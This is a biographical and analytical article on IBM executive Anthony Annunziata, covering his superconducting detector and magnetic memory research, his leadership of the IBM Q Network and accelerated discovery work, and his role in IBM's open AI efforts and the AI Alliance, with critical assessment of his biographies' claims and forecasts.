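# Anthony Annunziata: From Superconductor Physics and IBM Quantum Computing to Open-Source AI

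## Career in outline and research in physics and memory chips

Anthony J. Annunziata is a physicist and IBM executive who directs the company's work on open innovation in AI. He trained in superconductivity at Yale and spent his first years at IBM working on magnetic memory chips. He then ran the IBM Q Network, IBM's group of companies, universities and laboratories using its quantum computers. After that, he ran a platform for accelerated discovery, IBM's term for combining AI, high-performance computing and quantum computing to speed up scientific research. He also chairs the community board of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that promotes open AI. IBM and Meta launched the alliance in December 2023.

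His current job involves open-weight models and open-source AI. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters others can download and run, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Open-source AI is AI that others may use, study, modify and share, though people disagree about how much of the data and code developers must publish for it to qualify.

Much of the public record of his career consists of short biographies that he or IBM supplied to event organisers. These biographies give the order of his posts but few dates, so several dates in the table are inferences.

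| Dates | Place and post | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| To 2005 (inferred) | Colgate University, physics student | Class year of a student of the same name |
| By 2006 to 2010 | Yale University, doctoral research in applied physics | Papers from 2006; dissertation of 2010 |
| By late 2011 to about 2017 (end inferred) | IBM Research, magnetic memory | First IBM conference paper; launch of the next post's programme |
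| December 2017 to 2020 or later (inferred) | IBM, founder and head of the IBM Q Network | Launch of the network; a 2020 biography |
| Between 2020 and 2023 (inferred) | IBM, head of product and engineering for its AI-for-science platform | Order of posts in a later biography |
| From about 2023 (inferred) | IBM, director of AI open innovation | Launch of the AI Alliance |

Annunziata's doctorate is the best documented part of his career. *Tunable superconducting nanoinductors* (Annunziata, Santavicca and colleagues, 2010) cites his Yale dissertation from the same year. Three biographies give the degree as a PhD in applied physics: SXSW's *Anthony J Annunziata* (2020), and the undated *Dr. Anthony J. Annunziata* from the SUNY Research Foundation and *Anthony Annunziata* from The AI Conference.

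None of the three mentions a first degree, but it was probably in physics at Colgate University. Colgate's *Junior wins scholarship for molecular electronics research* is about an Anthony Annunziata of the class of 2005 who won a Goldwater Scholarship in 2004, one of 310 awarded from 1,113 nominations. The identification is based on name, field and dates, and the research is also similar. That student was studying how conducting carbon nanotubes behave at high frequencies, and went to Cornell's nanofabrication facility twice a week to make them. At Yale, Annunziata later made very thin wires by lithography and studied how they respond to fast signals.

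The year he joined IBM is undocumented, but his 2010 papers carry a Yale address, and by late 2011 he was presenting IBM work. He already had a connection with the company, since IBM Research helped pay for the 2009 Yale detector study and one of the study's authors worked at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights.

### Superconducting photon detectors

At Yale he worked on detectors that can register a single photon, or particle of light. Each is a wire about 100 nanometres wide, folded back and forth to cover a small square, and made of niobium or niobium nitride, which lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. *Reset dynamics and latching in niobium superconducting nanowire single-photon detectors* (Annunziata, Quaranta and colleagues, 2010) describes how such a detector responds to a photon and then resets. A steady current flows through the cold wire, just below the critical current,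 which is the most the wire can carry without losing its superconductivity. When a photon lands, it heats one spot enough to make it resistive. This resistance diverts the current into the readout circuit, where it produces the pulse that counts as a detection. With hardly any current left to heat it, the spot cools and becomes superconducting again, and the current flows back into the wire. Until most of the current has returned, the wire is likely to miss the next photon.

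How long the return takes depends on kinetic inductance, a circuit's resistance to changes in current that comes from the motion energy of the charge carriers and not from a magnetic field. The current recovers exponentially, with time constant

τ = L_K / R_L

where L_K is the wire's kinetic inductance and R_L the resistance of the readout circuit. After three time constants about 95% of the current is back, so the highest usable count rate is roughly 1/(3τ). One of the niobium detectors in the study had a wire 500 micrometres long and an inductance of 235 nanohenries. With a 50-ohm readout, τ is 4.7 nanoseconds and a full reset takes about 14, which would allow some 70 million counts a second. A detector with a larger light-catching area needs a longer wire, a longer wire has more kinetic inductance, and so the larger detector is slower.

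Niobium ought to help here, because a niobium wire has less kinetic inductance than a niobium nitride wire of the same shape. Early results were promising. *Superconducting niobium nanowire single photon detectors* (Annunziata, Frydman and colleagues, 2006) reported a reset time of about 2 nanoseconds, which kinetic inductance did not limit. *Niobium superconducting nanowire single-photon detectors* (Annunziata, Santavicca and colleagues, 2009) compared the two materials directly. The optimised large-area niobium detectors reset in about two-thirds of the time taken by niobium nitride detectors of the same geometry, but they detected only about 6% of single photons of blue light (470 nanometres). The niobium devices were also much more likely to latch, meaning that the hot spot never cools and the wire stays resistive and insensitive to further photons.

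The 2010 study of reset dynamics explained why. A current I in the wire stores an energy of ½L_K I², and when the hot spot forms, nearly all of it turns to heat there in less than a nanosecond. For the 500-micrometre detector carrying 8.1 microamperes, this is about 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, some 18 times the energy of the blue photon that started the process. The spot then cools, which raises the current it can carry without resistance, while the current in the wire returns. If the current climbs back past what the cooling spot can carry, it keeps heating the spot and the detector latches. Niobium is more prone to latching because its electrons shed heat to the lattice more slowly.

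This detector reset properly at 5 microamperes and latched at 8.1; in the simulation, the boundary was 7.1. That limit is a problem because a detector of this kind is efficient only when its current is close to the wire's critical current, which was 8.2 microamperes here. A lower readout resistance prevents latching by slowing the current's return, but this also lengthens the reset, so keeping the device stable sacrifices some of niobium's speed advantage.

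The simulations are fairly persuasive because Annunziata and colleagues took the parameters from independent measurements and did not adjust them to fit the data. An earlier model of latching in niobium nitride matched the data by fitting parameters, but it implied a thermal conductivity about a hundred times lower than direct measurement gives.

### Kinetic inductance as a component

The same property that slows a detector is useful to someone who wants a large inductance in a small space. In the nanoinductor paper, Annunziata and colleagues derived its size by setting the kinetic energy of the moving charge carriers equal to ½L_K I², which gives

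L_K = (m / 2n_s e²) × (l / wd)

Here m and e are the mass and charge of the electron, n_s is the density of the electron pairs that carry current in a superconductor, and l, w and d are the wire's length, width and thickness. A thinner wire holds fewer pairs, which have to move faster to carry the same current, so their total kinetic energy is greater.

At 2.5 kelvin their niobium nitride wires had about 1 nanohenry of kinetic inductance per micrometre, roughly a thousand times the magnetic inductance of a plain straight wire. A 105-micrometre wire therefore gives about 105 nanohenries, and folded up it fits in a square 5 micrometres on a side. A plain wire would have to be about 10 centimetres long to match it. Connected to a 47-picofarad capacitor, the folded wire resonates at

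f = 1 / (2π√(L_K C)) = 1 / (2π√(105 × 10⁻⁹ × 47 × 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 72 megahertz

In the experiment, the researchers did the reverse calculation, measuring the resonant frequency and solving for the inductance. "Tunable" in the title refers mainly to tuning by temperature. Warming the wire reduces the number of electron pairs and can raise the inductance more than threefold. At three times the inductance, the same circuit would resonate near 41 megahertz.

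The Yale group made and measured inductors. The paper lists quantum bits among the possible uses, along with photon detectors, metamaterials and compact filters. That suggestion drew on other researchers' designs, so it is only a slight connection to Annunziata's later work in quantum computing.

### Racetrack memory

At IBM, Annunziata moved to magnetic wires with his work on racetrack memory, which stores bits as a row of magnetised regions along a nanowire. Boundaries called domain walls separate regions of opposite magnetisation, and a pulse of current pushes the whole row of walls along the wire. A single fixed device can therefore read many bits as they move past it. According to IBM's *Magnetic spin and the future of data storage*, the aim was a memory as fast as flash and as cheap as magnetic disks, with a hundred times the capacity, and the IBM physicist Stuart Parkin began research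 on it in 2004.

IBM presented two advances in racetrack memory at the 2011 International Electron Devices Meeting, a conference on chip technology. *Racetrack memory* (2011) covered the physics of the wire, showing that current pulses lasting nanoseconds could move a series of domain walls at high speed. Annunziata was first author of the other paper, on manufacturing. His group built a 256-cell array of racetrack memory and integrated it with 90-nanometre CMOS, the standard technology for making transistors. The integration mattered because a memory is of little use unless it can share a chip with the circuits that drive it. The array was only a test structure, and would hold 32 bytes at one bit per cell.

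He continued working on racetrack memory for some years. Patent Leaderboard's *Anthony J. Annunziata*, a third-party tally, lists a 2014 patent on a racetrack memory with low-power writing. No product followed, and in an account that includes research from 2021, IBM acknowledged that engineers had not yet developed a prototype for consumer use.

### MRAM and the Samsung claim

Magnetoresistive random access memory (MRAM) stores bits as magnetic states and keeps them without power. Unlike racetrack memory, it has reached the market. Each cell has two magnetic layers with a thin insulator between them. The cell holds a 0 if both layers point the same way and a 1 if they point in opposite ways. The main engineering problem is how to flip one layer with little current while preventing it from flipping on its own afterwards.

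One of the two approaches Annunziata worked on was thermally assisted MRAM, in which a pulse of heat frees the storage layer's magnetization for writing and cooling fixes it again. Crocus Technology, which specialised in this method, announced joint development with IBM in October 2011 (*Crocus and IBM Sign Technology Development and Patent License Agreements*). By 2014 Annunziata was first author of a conference talk on the materials, *Recent Advances in Magnetic Tunnel Junction Materials and Stack for Thermally-Assisted Magnetic*, with Trouilloud and other co-authors from both companies. One difficulty was that embedding the memory among CMOS circuits exposes it to 400°C during manufacture. *Materials investigation for thermally assisted magnetic random access memory robust against 400C* demonstrated a stack of layers that survived this temperature.

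The other method, spin-transfer torque, needs no separate magnetic field. Electrons passing through the cell carry their magnetic orientation from one layer to the other and flip the second layer's orientation directly. IBM developed this version with Samsung. Annunziata and 12 others co-wrote *Dependence of Voltage and Size on Write Error Rates in Spin-Transfer Torque* (Park, Nowak and colleagues, 2016), which reports tests of 655 devices on a small research chip, with diameters from 50 down to 11 nanometres. All were written with 10-nanosecond pulses at an error rate of one in a million. One 11-nanometre device reached an error rate of 7 in 10 billion writes with a current of 7.5 microamperes.

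His 2020 SXSW biography credits him with "leading a team developing and commercializing magnetoresistive random access memory, now used by Samsung". SXSW notes that participants write such descriptions themselves. The papers and patents show that he helped develop MRAM. His first authorship of the 2014 talk is consistent with his leading a team, but the only direct evidence that he did is in the biographies. IBM's July 2016 announcement of the 11-nanometre result, reproduced in CDRinfo's *IBM And Samsung Researchers Demonstrate ST-MRAM Scalability at 11nm* (2016), named Daniel Worledge as senior manager of the MRAM team and did not mention Annunziata. He may have led a group under Worledge. Some of the groundwork predates his time at IBM. In *Spin-Transfer-Torque MRAM*, Worledge dates IBM's discovery of the key magnetic property of the layers to 2009, when Annunziata was at Yale.

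The words "now used by Samsung" are the weakest part of the claim. Samsung does sell MRAM. In March 2019 it announced mass production of its first commercial embedded version, which it said was based on its own 28-nanometre process (Samsung, 2019). A conference report by the trade site SemiWiki lists results from the "IBM-Samsung MRAM Alliance" separately from Samsung's 28-nanometre embedded memory, which suggests two programmes. Know-how could easily have passed between the partners, but these records contain no evidence that Samsung's product came from work by Annunziata's team. Establishing that would require a licence or a statement from Samsung. The wording also changed between biographies. The SUNY Research Foundation version, probably the later of the two because it counts more patents, keeps the claim to have commercialised MRAM but omits Samsung. The AI Conference's version, later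 still, refers only generally to research on superconductors and spintronics, or electronics that uses magnetic spin.

### Patents

The same biographies put his patent total at 89 in 2020, 96 in the undated SUNY text from his time as director of the IBM Q Network, and 105 in the AI Conference text, which must date from after the AI Alliance's launch in December 2023. Patent Leaderboard's independent count is close to the last figure, at 103 issued patents. IBM is an owner of 100 of them, Samsung of two and Crocus of several.

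These numbers are accurate enough, but they overstate the number of separate inventions, because one invention can produce several patents. Of 25 patents issued to him between November 2016 and July 2017, four have the same title, "Magnetic tunnel junction based chip identification", and the same co-inventors. All but one of the 25 titles concern magnetic devices, and many address problems in making them, such as short circuits, etching, or protective coatings that damage the layers beneath. The rise from 89 to 105 does not point to new inventions in quantum computing or AI either. The three newest patents listed in TREA's *Anthony J. Annunziata*, issued in 2021 and 2022, years after he had left memory research, are also about magnetic memory.

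## IBM's quantum network and the move to AI for science

In about 2017 Annunziata moved from memory chips to quantum computing, just as IBM was starting to sell access to its machines. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which IBM makes from superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit is always one or the other. Several qubits can also share a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, which soon exhausts an ordinary computer's memory. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The Quantum Decade* puts the requirement at 17 megabytes for 20 qubits and 17 gigabytes for 30. At that rate, 50 qubits would need about 18 million gigabytes.

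Reading the qubits yields only one string of 0s and 1s, so a quantum program has to make wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Programmers know how to do this only for some problems. Chemistry is a natural candidate because molecules obey quantum mechanics. Qubits make frequent errors. The most ambitious uses require fault tolerance, which means correcting errors quickly enough for a long calculation to finish reliably.

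### How the IBM Q Network worked

IBM launched the network on 14 December 2017 with 12 organisations. IBM's launch release (2017) lists eight companies (JPMorgan Chase, Barclays, Daimler, Honda, Samsung, Hitachi Metals, JSR and Nagase) and four research institutions (Keio University, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Oxford University and the University of Melbourne). Members could run programs over the internet on a 20-qubit machine, with a 50-qubit one to follow. IBM also gave them programming tools and help from its specialists.

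The network grew out of the IBM Q Experience, a free public service on which 60,000 people had run 1.7 million experiments. *IBM Enters Quantum Computing Business with First Paying Customers* (Feldman, 2017) reports that JPMorgan planned to study trading and risk, Daimler to study battery materials and vehicle routes, and Samsung to study materials for microelectronics. The research institutions acted as regional hubs and gave their own partners access.

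IBM collected fees from its customers, but it also needed their knowledge. It had a machine with no proven use, and the people most likely to find one worked in banks, carmakers and chemical companies. Geoff Woollacott and Stephanie Long, analysts quoted by the trade site ARN at the launch, thought IBM could not create a market by itself. Tom's Hardware's *IBM Boasts 100 Clients for Its Quantum Computing Service* describes a longer-term bet that if developers started learning on IBM's systems early, software for those systems would exist by the time the hardware was good enough. Daimler's work fits this description. Its researchers wrote algorithms to model the energy of certain molecules, and expected to simulate a whole battery once the machines were more powerful.

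The network had 40 clients by January 2019 and more than 100 a year later. At that time, SiliconANGLE's *IBM expands Q Network to advance quantum computing* (2020) named Goldman Sachs, Delta Airlines and Los Alamos National Laboratory among the new members. *The Quantum Decade* later gave a count of 210, and Electronic Specifier's *IBM targets quantum advantage by 2026* (2025) gave 275. IBM, which has renamed it the IBM Quantum Network, now reports more than 300.

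That total is a poor measure of commercial demand because it includes more than 65 commercial partners and startups and more than 35 research hubs, along with just over 50 industry clients. Clients sign a contract for computer access, while startups can join through a support programme. The growth shows that many organisations wanted to learn about quantum computing, but not that they found it useful.

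### What Annunziata built

His biographies describe his role differently. The SUNY Research Foundation's says he "founded and leads the IBM Q Network". SXSW's describes him as the executive "responsible for the creation, growth and success" of IBM's worldwide quantum business, and the latest, from The AI Conference, says he "founded" that business.

There is good evidence that he led the network. In February 2019 he chaired a discussion at an IBM conference with researchers from member companies Daimler, ExxonMobil and JPMorgan (a recording appears in insideHPC's *The State of Quantum Computing in 2019*). He was still its director in March 2021, when he was interviewed for *IBM, Cleveland Clinic Begin 10-Year AI, Quantum, Cloud Partnership* (AIwire, 2021). The only evidence that he founded it is in the biographies. This is plausible because he ran it so early, but Dario Gil, then IBM's vice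 president for AI and IBM Q, spoke for the network at its launch.

The claim to have founded the whole business is much harder to accept. IBM (2017) announced in March of that year, nine months before the network existed, that it would build quantum computers for commercial use, offer them through its cloud and look for applications with industry partners. The network carried out the last part of that plan, and other people ran other parts. Jay Gambetta, a physicist who had worked at IBM since about 2011, led much of the technical work. When Gambetta became director of IBM Research, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that Gambetta had "helped build IBM's quantum program from a science project into an industry-defining platform", according to Government Technology. *The Quantum Decade* also lists Scott Crowder as vice president for adoption and business development and Joseph Broz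 as vice president for growth and markets.

The evidence therefore supports, at most, the claim that Annunziata founded and led IBM's customer network. This was a substantial job, since IBM found its first paying quantum customers through the network, but he did it within a business that several executives built.

### The forecasts

In January 2019 Annunziata told the trade publication Light Reading that IBM expected the first commercial applications in about five years. He said nobody yet knew what they would be, but he thought they would probably be in chemistry or materials. His 2020 SXSW biography gave the network's goal as "launching the first practical applications of quantum computing by the middle of this decade".

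This was an ordinary view for the time. In December 2017, Woollacott and Long had put commercial usefulness at least three to seven years away, or 2020 to 2024 at the earliest. In its launch-day post, *Getting the World Quantum Ready*, IBM put fault tolerance a decade or more away but expected the first signs of an advantage from less perfect machines. Chemistry was also IBM's standard example and appears in its March 2017 announcement, so Annunziata deserves no special credit for naming it.

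A fair test of a "commercial application" is whether a company uses a quantum computer in its normal work because the result is better, faster or cheaper than it could get otherwise, counting all the costs. Selling computer time is not enough, because IBM already had paying customers when Annunziata made the forecast. Learning is not enough either. In January 2020 Gil said that "value is being created today" because clients were finding out what the technology could do for them (Wall Street Journal, cited in Inside Quantum Technology, 2020). By that standard, the forecast would have come true almost as soon as Annunziata made it.

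IBM's definition of "quantum advantage" has changed. In January 2020, Digital Journal gave it as the point at which applications deliver "a significant, practical benefit" beyond classical (ordinary) computers. In 2025, Electronic Specifier reported a definition that included cost-effectiveness. In July 2026, IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* required only a computation beyond what classical computing can do alone and a rigorous check of the result, not practical benefit or cost-effectiveness. This newest definition describes a scientific advantage, which a company could achieve even if no one had a business reason to use the machine.

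The evidence is fairly decisive that Annunziata's 2019 forecast of commercial applications within five years was wrong. In November 2025, almost two years after that period ended, IBM (2025) still listed quantum advantage as a target for the end of 2026 and fault tolerance as a target for 2029. If IBM's quantum computers had not yet beaten classical machines on efficiency, accuracy and cost, they could hardly have had commercial applications by 2024.

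IBM then met its scientific target. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation that took a quantum computer about 15 minutes and would take leading classical methods infeasibly long (IBM, 2026). The task was sampling, which means producing strings of bits with the same probabilities as a quantum circuit. In earlier experiments of this kind, nobody could check the answer once the task was too hard for classical computers.

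The researchers got round this by starting with a circuit of a type that classical computers can simulate, and checking the machine's output against the simulation. They then added 468 operations called T gates, which make simulation very hard, and kept the same built-in error checks, discarding runs that failed them. Using both sets of checks, they found with 95% confidence that the accuracy of the hard calculation was at least 0.284, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

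A second result, which IBM (2026) announced with the software company Qedma, is closer to what Annunziata had predicted. The researchers used up to 74 qubits to simulate how a magnetic material behaves when regular pulses drive it. At that size, the classical methods gave conflicting results, even on Fugaku, one of the most powerful supercomputers. The quantum results stayed consistent and showed long-lasting oscillations. The researchers also checked them on machines of a different design made by Quantinuum.

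Neither result proves that no classical method could catch up. Other researchers reproduced the results of a 2023 IBM experiment on a laptop within weeks, according to the newsletter Quantum Pirates in *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC, AT&T and D-Wave, ZuriQ, Multiverse*. Its author still found the 2026 evidence credible against the methods tried so far, partly because IBM has published the circuits for others to challenge. In November, Vellante (2026) wrote in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* that the advantage target was generally accepted as met.

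The commercial value of quantum computing is still unproven. According to the same newsletter, none of the July papers compares the full cost of the quantum work, including discarded runs, specialist labour and checking, with the cost of doing it on ordinary processors. Gambetta has set industry impact by 2028 as the next milestone, and Vellante thinks such impact is still years away. Krishna expects a measurable effect on IBM's financial results in 2028 or 2029, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM CEO Expects Quantum Computing to Drive Revenue by 2020s* (2026). Even that would not prove that the technology is commercially useful to IBM's customers, since IBM could earn more from access and consulting while they were still experimenting.

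The best evidence on the other side is a materials simulation by Q-CTRL, a software company in the network. Quantum Pirates reports that the simulation took two minutes on IBM hardware, compared with 100 hours using leading classical solvers. A materials company might well pay for a speed-up like that. But it is still a demonstration, and the same report puts the first positive returns in 2027 at the earliest.

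So Annunziata's 2019 forecast was wrong on timing, by about four years if Gambetta's new date holds. The 2020 statement is a little easier to defend, because it was a goal and "practical" is a looser word than "commercial". IBM arguably just about reached that goal, if 2026 counts as the middle of the decade and a new result in physics counts as a practical application. It did not reach it on the more natural reading, which requires the application to be useful to the network's corporate members.

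### Accelerated discovery

Annunziata's next job grew out of the network. In March 2021, while he was still its director, IBM and the Cleveland Clinic announced a ten-year partnership called a Discovery Accelerator, which combined AI, cloud computing and a quantum computer for medical research. He told AIwire that AI and conventional high-performance computing would help right away, while quantum computing would "take a few years to further mature". He also said the Clinic's use of the quantum computer would help IBM refine its technology plans.

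An example from the Clinic supports his view of what would help first. One of its researchers was searching for existing drugs that might work against COVID-19. The search took months on the Clinic's own systems but a week on an IBM supercomputer, without using a quantum computer.

Annunziata expected the Clinic's first quantum computer by early to mid-2022, but IBM did not unveil it until March 2023. Addison Snell, an analyst at Intersect360 Research, praised the partnership when IBM announced it but worried that IBM was "better at selling what they might have in the future" than what it could deploy.

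By the undated fourth edition of *The Quantum Decade*, Annunziata was Director of Accelerated Discovery, still within IBM Quantum. In accelerated discovery, software gathers what scientists already know about a class of materials, an AI model proposes new candidates, simulations on powerful computers narrow them down, and automated equipment tests those that remain. Quantum computers would eventually take over the simulations that classical computers do badly.

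In February 2022, IBM announced a similar partnership with the government of Quebec (IBM, 2022). In an unsigned post, IBM Research promised a quantum computer at its plant in Bromont and a new AI computing cluster in the province. Researchers would use them to work on carbon capture, energy storage, medicines and semiconductors, aiming to find new materials "at a faster rate than ever before".

IBM delivered the quantum computer, which opened with a 127-qubit processor on 22 September 2023, about 19 months after the post (IBM Research, *IBM and PINQ² unveil utility-scale quantum computer in Québec*, 2023). By then another executive, Ruoyi Zhou, was running the Discovery Accelerator programme. IBM owns and maintains the machine, and PINQ², a non-profit founded by the Quebec government and the University of Sherbrooke, has exclusive use of it under a five-year contract. IT World Canada's *IBM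 Canada and PINQ² unveil Canada's first Quantum System One* also mentions a high-performance computing centre in Sherbrooke that PINQ² would use alongside it. This may be the cluster that IBM promised, though the article doesn't make the connection.

There is much less evidence of faster discovery. Two years after the opening, the news was still mainly about who could use the machine. In November 2025, IVADO (2025), a Montreal research consortium, announced access for its five universities. The same week, the consultancy Levio (2025) became the first systems integrator with access, and described earlier use as mostly research and development. IBM (2025) and Polytechnique Montréal announced a tool to help the forestry industry decide what to make from raw wood, but had not yet developed it. None of these announcements was about a new material, battery or medicine.

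The Cleveland accelerator has produced more. According to a Clinic interview in Intelligent Health.tech's *Driving discovery*, the Clinic and IBM have more than 50 joint projects, including seven quantum projects already under way. IBM also lists a simulation in which the Clinic and the Japanese institute RIKEN combined quantum computers with supercomputers to model a 12,635-atom protein complex. Even there, quantum computing accounts for a small share of the projects, which is consistent with Annunziata's remarks in 2021.

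According to The AI Conference's biography, Annunziata started an IBM platform that combined AI with high-performance computing to speed up science, and ran its product and engineering work. The biography doesn't name the platform, and it is unclear which IBM product it was. Such a project fits the company's plans. In AZoLifeSciences' *How can the adoption of AI technology accelerate drug discovery?* (2023), an IBM colleague describes joining a new Accelerated Discovery team that was to deliver AI tools to scientists on a large scale.

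*IBM and the Government of Quebec establish an innovative partnership* (Nieuwbourg) mentions two candidates for the platform: a generative modelling kit, which proposes new molecules or materials, and RoboRXN, an automated chemistry laboratory. Both look more like parts of a platform than a whole one, and nothing connects either to Annunziata by name. A product announcement or technical paper naming him would settle the question and show whether scientists outside IBM ever used what he built.

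## Open AI at IBM and the founding of the AI Alliance

Around 2023, Annunziata moved from the AI-for-science platform to become IBM's Director of AI Open Innovation. According to his AI Conference biography, he leads the company's work on open-source AI software, open data and models, partnerships, and developer relations (helping outside programmers build on IBM's technology). By August 2026, his title was Director of AI Open Innovation and Amplification.

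The biography also says he "transformed IBM's product strategy to be based on open technologies". IBM does use a lot of open technology. It bought Red Hat, a leading open-source software company, in 2019, about four years before Annunziata took the job. The business school IMD's account of IBM's AI strategy includes the opening of the Granite models. In October 2026 IBM's *Artificial intelligence news* reported version 1.0 of llm-d, open-source software for running large language models efficiently. IBM founded the project in 2025 with Red Hat, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and Nvidia.

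But IBM also relies heavily on closed models. In May 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) described it as an integrator that has its own models but emphasises partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. In August IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI that includes joint sales and products for financial services, government, telecommunications and retail. Open technology is therefore part of IBM's product strategy rather than its basis. The biography dates from about 2024, when its description of IBM may have been more accurate. But no independent source credits Annunziata with changing the company's strategy, and Red Hat's place in that strategy predates him.

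### Granite and InstructLab

Granite is IBM's family of open-weight models for business use. *Open Source AI*, Annunziata's slides for a September 2024 talk, listed language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and coding models with up to 34 billion. The family also had specialised models for time series, geospatial data, molecules and function calling, in which a model operates other software.

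IBM released Granite 3.0 the following month under the Apache 2.0 licence, and used the same licence for Granite 4.0 in October 2025. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models without paying IBM, provided they keep the legal notices and mark their changes. It doesn't oblige IBM to publish the training data. IBM makes its money from services around the models. According to TechRadar's *Knowledge and community*, for example, IBM indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims over Granite if they use the models on watsonx.ai, its commercial platform.

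InstructLab, which IBM and Red Hat launched in 2024, was a way for outsiders to improve such models. Adding specialist knowledge to a model normally takes thousands of training examples, which few experts have time to write. Annunziata presented a method that needs much less from them:

1. Contributors supply source documents and add tasks to a taxonomy, a shared tree of subjects and skills. An insurer might add its claims rules and a few sample questions about them.
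2. A teacher model uses this material to generate questions and answers, potentially millions of them.
3. Critic models remove examples that are wrong, badly written or on prohibited subjects.
4. A student model trains on the remaining examples.

Contributors submitted their additions through the code-sharing site GitHub, much as programmers submit changes to open-source software. Annunziata used the phrase "Models as code?" for this in his slides. The student will learn any mistake that the teacher makes and the critics miss, such as a misreading of the insurer's rules.

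InstructLab's main legacy seems to be in Red Hat's commercial software. In October 2025 Red Hat announced a new version of its AI platform with separate tools for customising models, which it described as building on InstructLab. That is a reasonable outcome for the technology, but more modest than a public taxonomy that keeps improving a shared family of models.

### The launch of the AI Alliance

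IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with 57 named members, including themselves. The members included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI, NASA, the US National Science Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN and more than a dozen universities. Some already worked with IBM, including Keio University through the IBM Q Network and the Cleveland Clinic on accelerated discovery.

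BigDATAwire noted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business had stayed out of the alliance. Anthropic was absent too. Weiss (2023) reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* that Darío Gil, then head of IBM Research, complained that discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". When asked which ones, Gil replied, "You know who," without naming any.

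The founders had not agreed on what "open" meant. Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president for AI research, said the Alliance would form a working group on the question and might define several levels of openness. Lazzaro (2023) was sceptical in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, because researchers had recently called Meta's claim that its Llama 2 model was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Lazzaro suggested that Meta was trying to change the standard instead of meeting it, and asked whether the Alliance might mainly benefit established companies. The presence of CERN, the Linux Foundation and so many universities was some reassurance.

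According to his biography, Annunziata "led the creation and launch" of the Alliance with Meta. He may have done so behind the scenes, but Gil, Raghavan and Krishna, the chief executive, spoke for IBM at the time. The first firm evidence of his role is from September 2024, when he was co-chair of the steering committee. Three months later TechRadar called him the Alliance's lead. As with the IBM Q Network, there is good evidence that he ran the organisation, but the only evidence that he created it is his own biography.

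### Membership

The Alliance had 117 member organisations in 22 countries by September 2024 and more than 140 by December. It reported more than 180 in June 2025. In July 2026, Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance* gave the total as 205 members in 29 countries.

This growth doesn't measure how much the members do. Basic membership is free and by invitation, but the AI Alliance expects each organisation to give time, staff or other resources to at least one working group or project. According to the AI Alliance's *How does an organization apply for membership?*, an applicant first enquires and then discusses what it could contribute in an online meeting.

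The reported number of projects has fallen as membership has grown. TechRadar counted 93 active projects in December 2024, when the Alliance had about 140 members, while the July 2026 figure was "more than 30". The Alliance may have merged or closed small projects, or begun counting differently.

### A charity and a trade association

At the launch, Gil said the Alliance was still working out its governance and might become an external nonprofit. On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofits. One, now called the AI Alliance Community, is for research and education and falls under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. The other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6) for industry standards, policy and advocacy. The Alliance has used several names for the trade association, including AI Alliance Innovation Association.

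In November 2026 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, was still considering the charity's application for tax-exempt status, according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page, although the announcement had called the charity "registered". Recognition can date back to incorporation if a charity applies within 27 months. Until the IRS recognizes the charity, donors can't be sure that their gifts are tax-deductible.

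US law gives the two organisations very different freedom to lobby. A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and attempts to influence legislation may not be a substantial part of its work. A charity that wants a more exact limit can choose a spending test. It may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual spending on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the limit is

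$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

and no more than a quarter of that can go on urging the public to lobby.

A 501(c)(6) association promotes its members' common business interests and can lobby for them without any such ceiling. Companies can usually deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share that pays for lobbying. The AI Alliance tells prospective members this and is open about the association's purpose. It warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and plans to run a publicity campaign, brief Congress and the administration, and propose a policy framework for AI.

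The association is funded by dues, which under an earlier scale ranged from $1,250 a year for a small company to $75,000 for an "anchor member". Companies in the top tier now get a seat on the policy steering committee, and those in the next tier can vote for its members. The charity depends on donations and on the people and equipment that members provide. The two organizations together want to raise more than $100 million for open data, models and agents. That equals a year's dues from more than 1,300 anchor members at the old rate, so most of it will have to come from large donors. The amounts IBM and Meta have given are not public.

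Meta's role has shrunk. Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative were the founding co-chairs of both boards, but by mid-2026 the AI Alliance listed nobody from Meta on either. The trade association still lists Meta as a member. Yann LeCun joined the Alliance as chief science advisor in April 2026 and later appeared on the charity's board, but he is a former Meta scientist and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs.

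| Date | Charity's board | Trade association's board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata and a Meta representative as co-chairs; members from BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons and ETH Zurich | Annunziata and a Meta representative as co-chairs; members from Aitomatic and ServiceNow |
| Mid-2026 | Annunziata; members from Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl and MLCommons | Annunziata; members from Aitomatic and BrightQuery |
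| August 2026 | Annunziata as chairman; members from Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl and MLCommons; LeCun | Annunziata |
| Late November 2026 | Members from Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl and MLCommons; LeCun | Nobody listed |

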